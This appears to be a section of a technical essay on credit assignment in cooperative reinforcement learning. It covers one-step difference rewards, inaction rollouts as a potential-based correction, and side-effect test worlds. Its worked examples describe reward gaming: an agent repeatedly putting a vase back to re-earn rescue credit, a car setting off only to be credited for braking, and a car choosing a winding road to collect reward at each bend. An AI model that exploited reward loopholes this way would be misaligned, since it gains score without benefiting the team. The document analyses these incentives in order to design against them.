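A one-step difference reward gives no credit for a benefit that arrives later, and its sum over several steps can reward a crew for letting a fire grow. Inaction rollouts, applied to the team's return, would fix both problems. Let V₀(s) be the team's return from state s onward if the agent does nothing. In a deterministic world without discounting, the credit for a step is

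credit = team reward for the step + V₀(new state) − V₀(old state)

This is a potential function with Φ = V₀. Over a whole episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the one-step comparison with rollouts gives the agent, step by step, a total credit equal to the team's return minus what it would have been had the agent never acted.

| Plan for the three-step fire | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum with rollouts | Sum without rollouts |
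|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the fire out at once | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Hold it back in every step | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Let it grow, then hold it back | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

With rollouts, the sums rank the plans correctly, and the credit for step 1 already favours putting the fire out.

Rollouts don't have this effect in a side-effect penalty, because the penalty is a distance and a distance can't be negative. The terms cancel only if the penalty can also be negative, which offsets earlier penalties, as in the version by Griffin and colleagues.

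*Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao, 2023) uses a closely related method to test self-driving cars. It trains the other vehicles in a simulation to provoke a crash with the car under test. The method compares what happens if a vehicle is removed from this step onward with what happens if it is removed from the next step onward. The formula amounts to the one above, except that the vehicle is absent instead of idle and there is discounting. The paper reports that this method produced crashes considerably better than shared or individual rewards did.

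Simulating every future to its end would take too long, so Ayvaz and colleagues trained a network to estimate the return without the vehicle. Errors in this estimate can slow learning, but they are less harmful than errors in COMA's critic because the potential's intermediate terms cancel even when its values are wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists estimating counterfactuals for large teams as an open problem, along with teams whose members change.

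### Side-effect worlds as tests for difference rewards

Researchers could also test difference rewards in the small test environments that revealed bad incentives in side-effect penalties. This is only a proposal so far, but the results are easy to work out on paper.

On the sushi belt, both routes to the goal take equally long and the score doesn't include the person's meal. A difference reward therefore gives the agent no reason either to take the sushi or to leave it alone. Because the agent passes or fails by chance, this world tests the score more than the baseline.

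The vase on the belt is a harder test. Suppose the team loses 100 when the vase breaks. A one-step difference reward rewards a rescue only if the vase would otherwise have broken in that step, so the agent waits until the last moment. It can then put the vase back on the belt and rescue it again. Three rescues earn it 300, although the team is no better off than after one. With rollouts, the agent loses 100 each time it puts the vase back, so three rescues earn it only 100 in total.

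In the red-light world, suppose the reward is 50 for reaching B and −100 for hitting the pedestrian. The car needs one step to get moving and then rolls until it brakes. The default action is to do nothing.

| Plan | Team return | Sum of one-step difference rewards | Sum with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the light | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Stop at the light and stay there | 0 | 100 | 0 |
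| Stop, then drive on to B | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The car had no reason to brake under a stepwise penalty. One-step difference rewards give it a reason to set off just so that it can brake, because it earns 100 for avoiding a collision that its own driving made likely. It then gains nothing by finishing the trip, since it would roll into B even if it did nothing in the last step. Rollouts correct both errors here.

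### A safe default for credit

An unsafe default does no harm in a difference reward when all agents choose once, but over many steps it rewards agents for being in danger. Suppose a car can take two roads to B that take equally long, one straight and the other with 20 bends. If crashing at a bend gives a reward of −100 and the default is to do nothing, the car gets 100 at every bend for not crashing. The winding road then gives it 2,000 more reward than the straight one.

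If the default is to follow the road, as researchers have suggested for side-effect penalties, the car earns no extra reward at the bends and so has no incentive to prefer them. Rollouts would also remove that incentive, but they require a longer simulation.

Using a safe default policy in this way is only a proposal. The closest tested method is Huang's for simulated cars, which uses a past steering action as the default. But past actions aren't necessarily safe, because one that kept the car on the road at one bend may take it off the road at the next.
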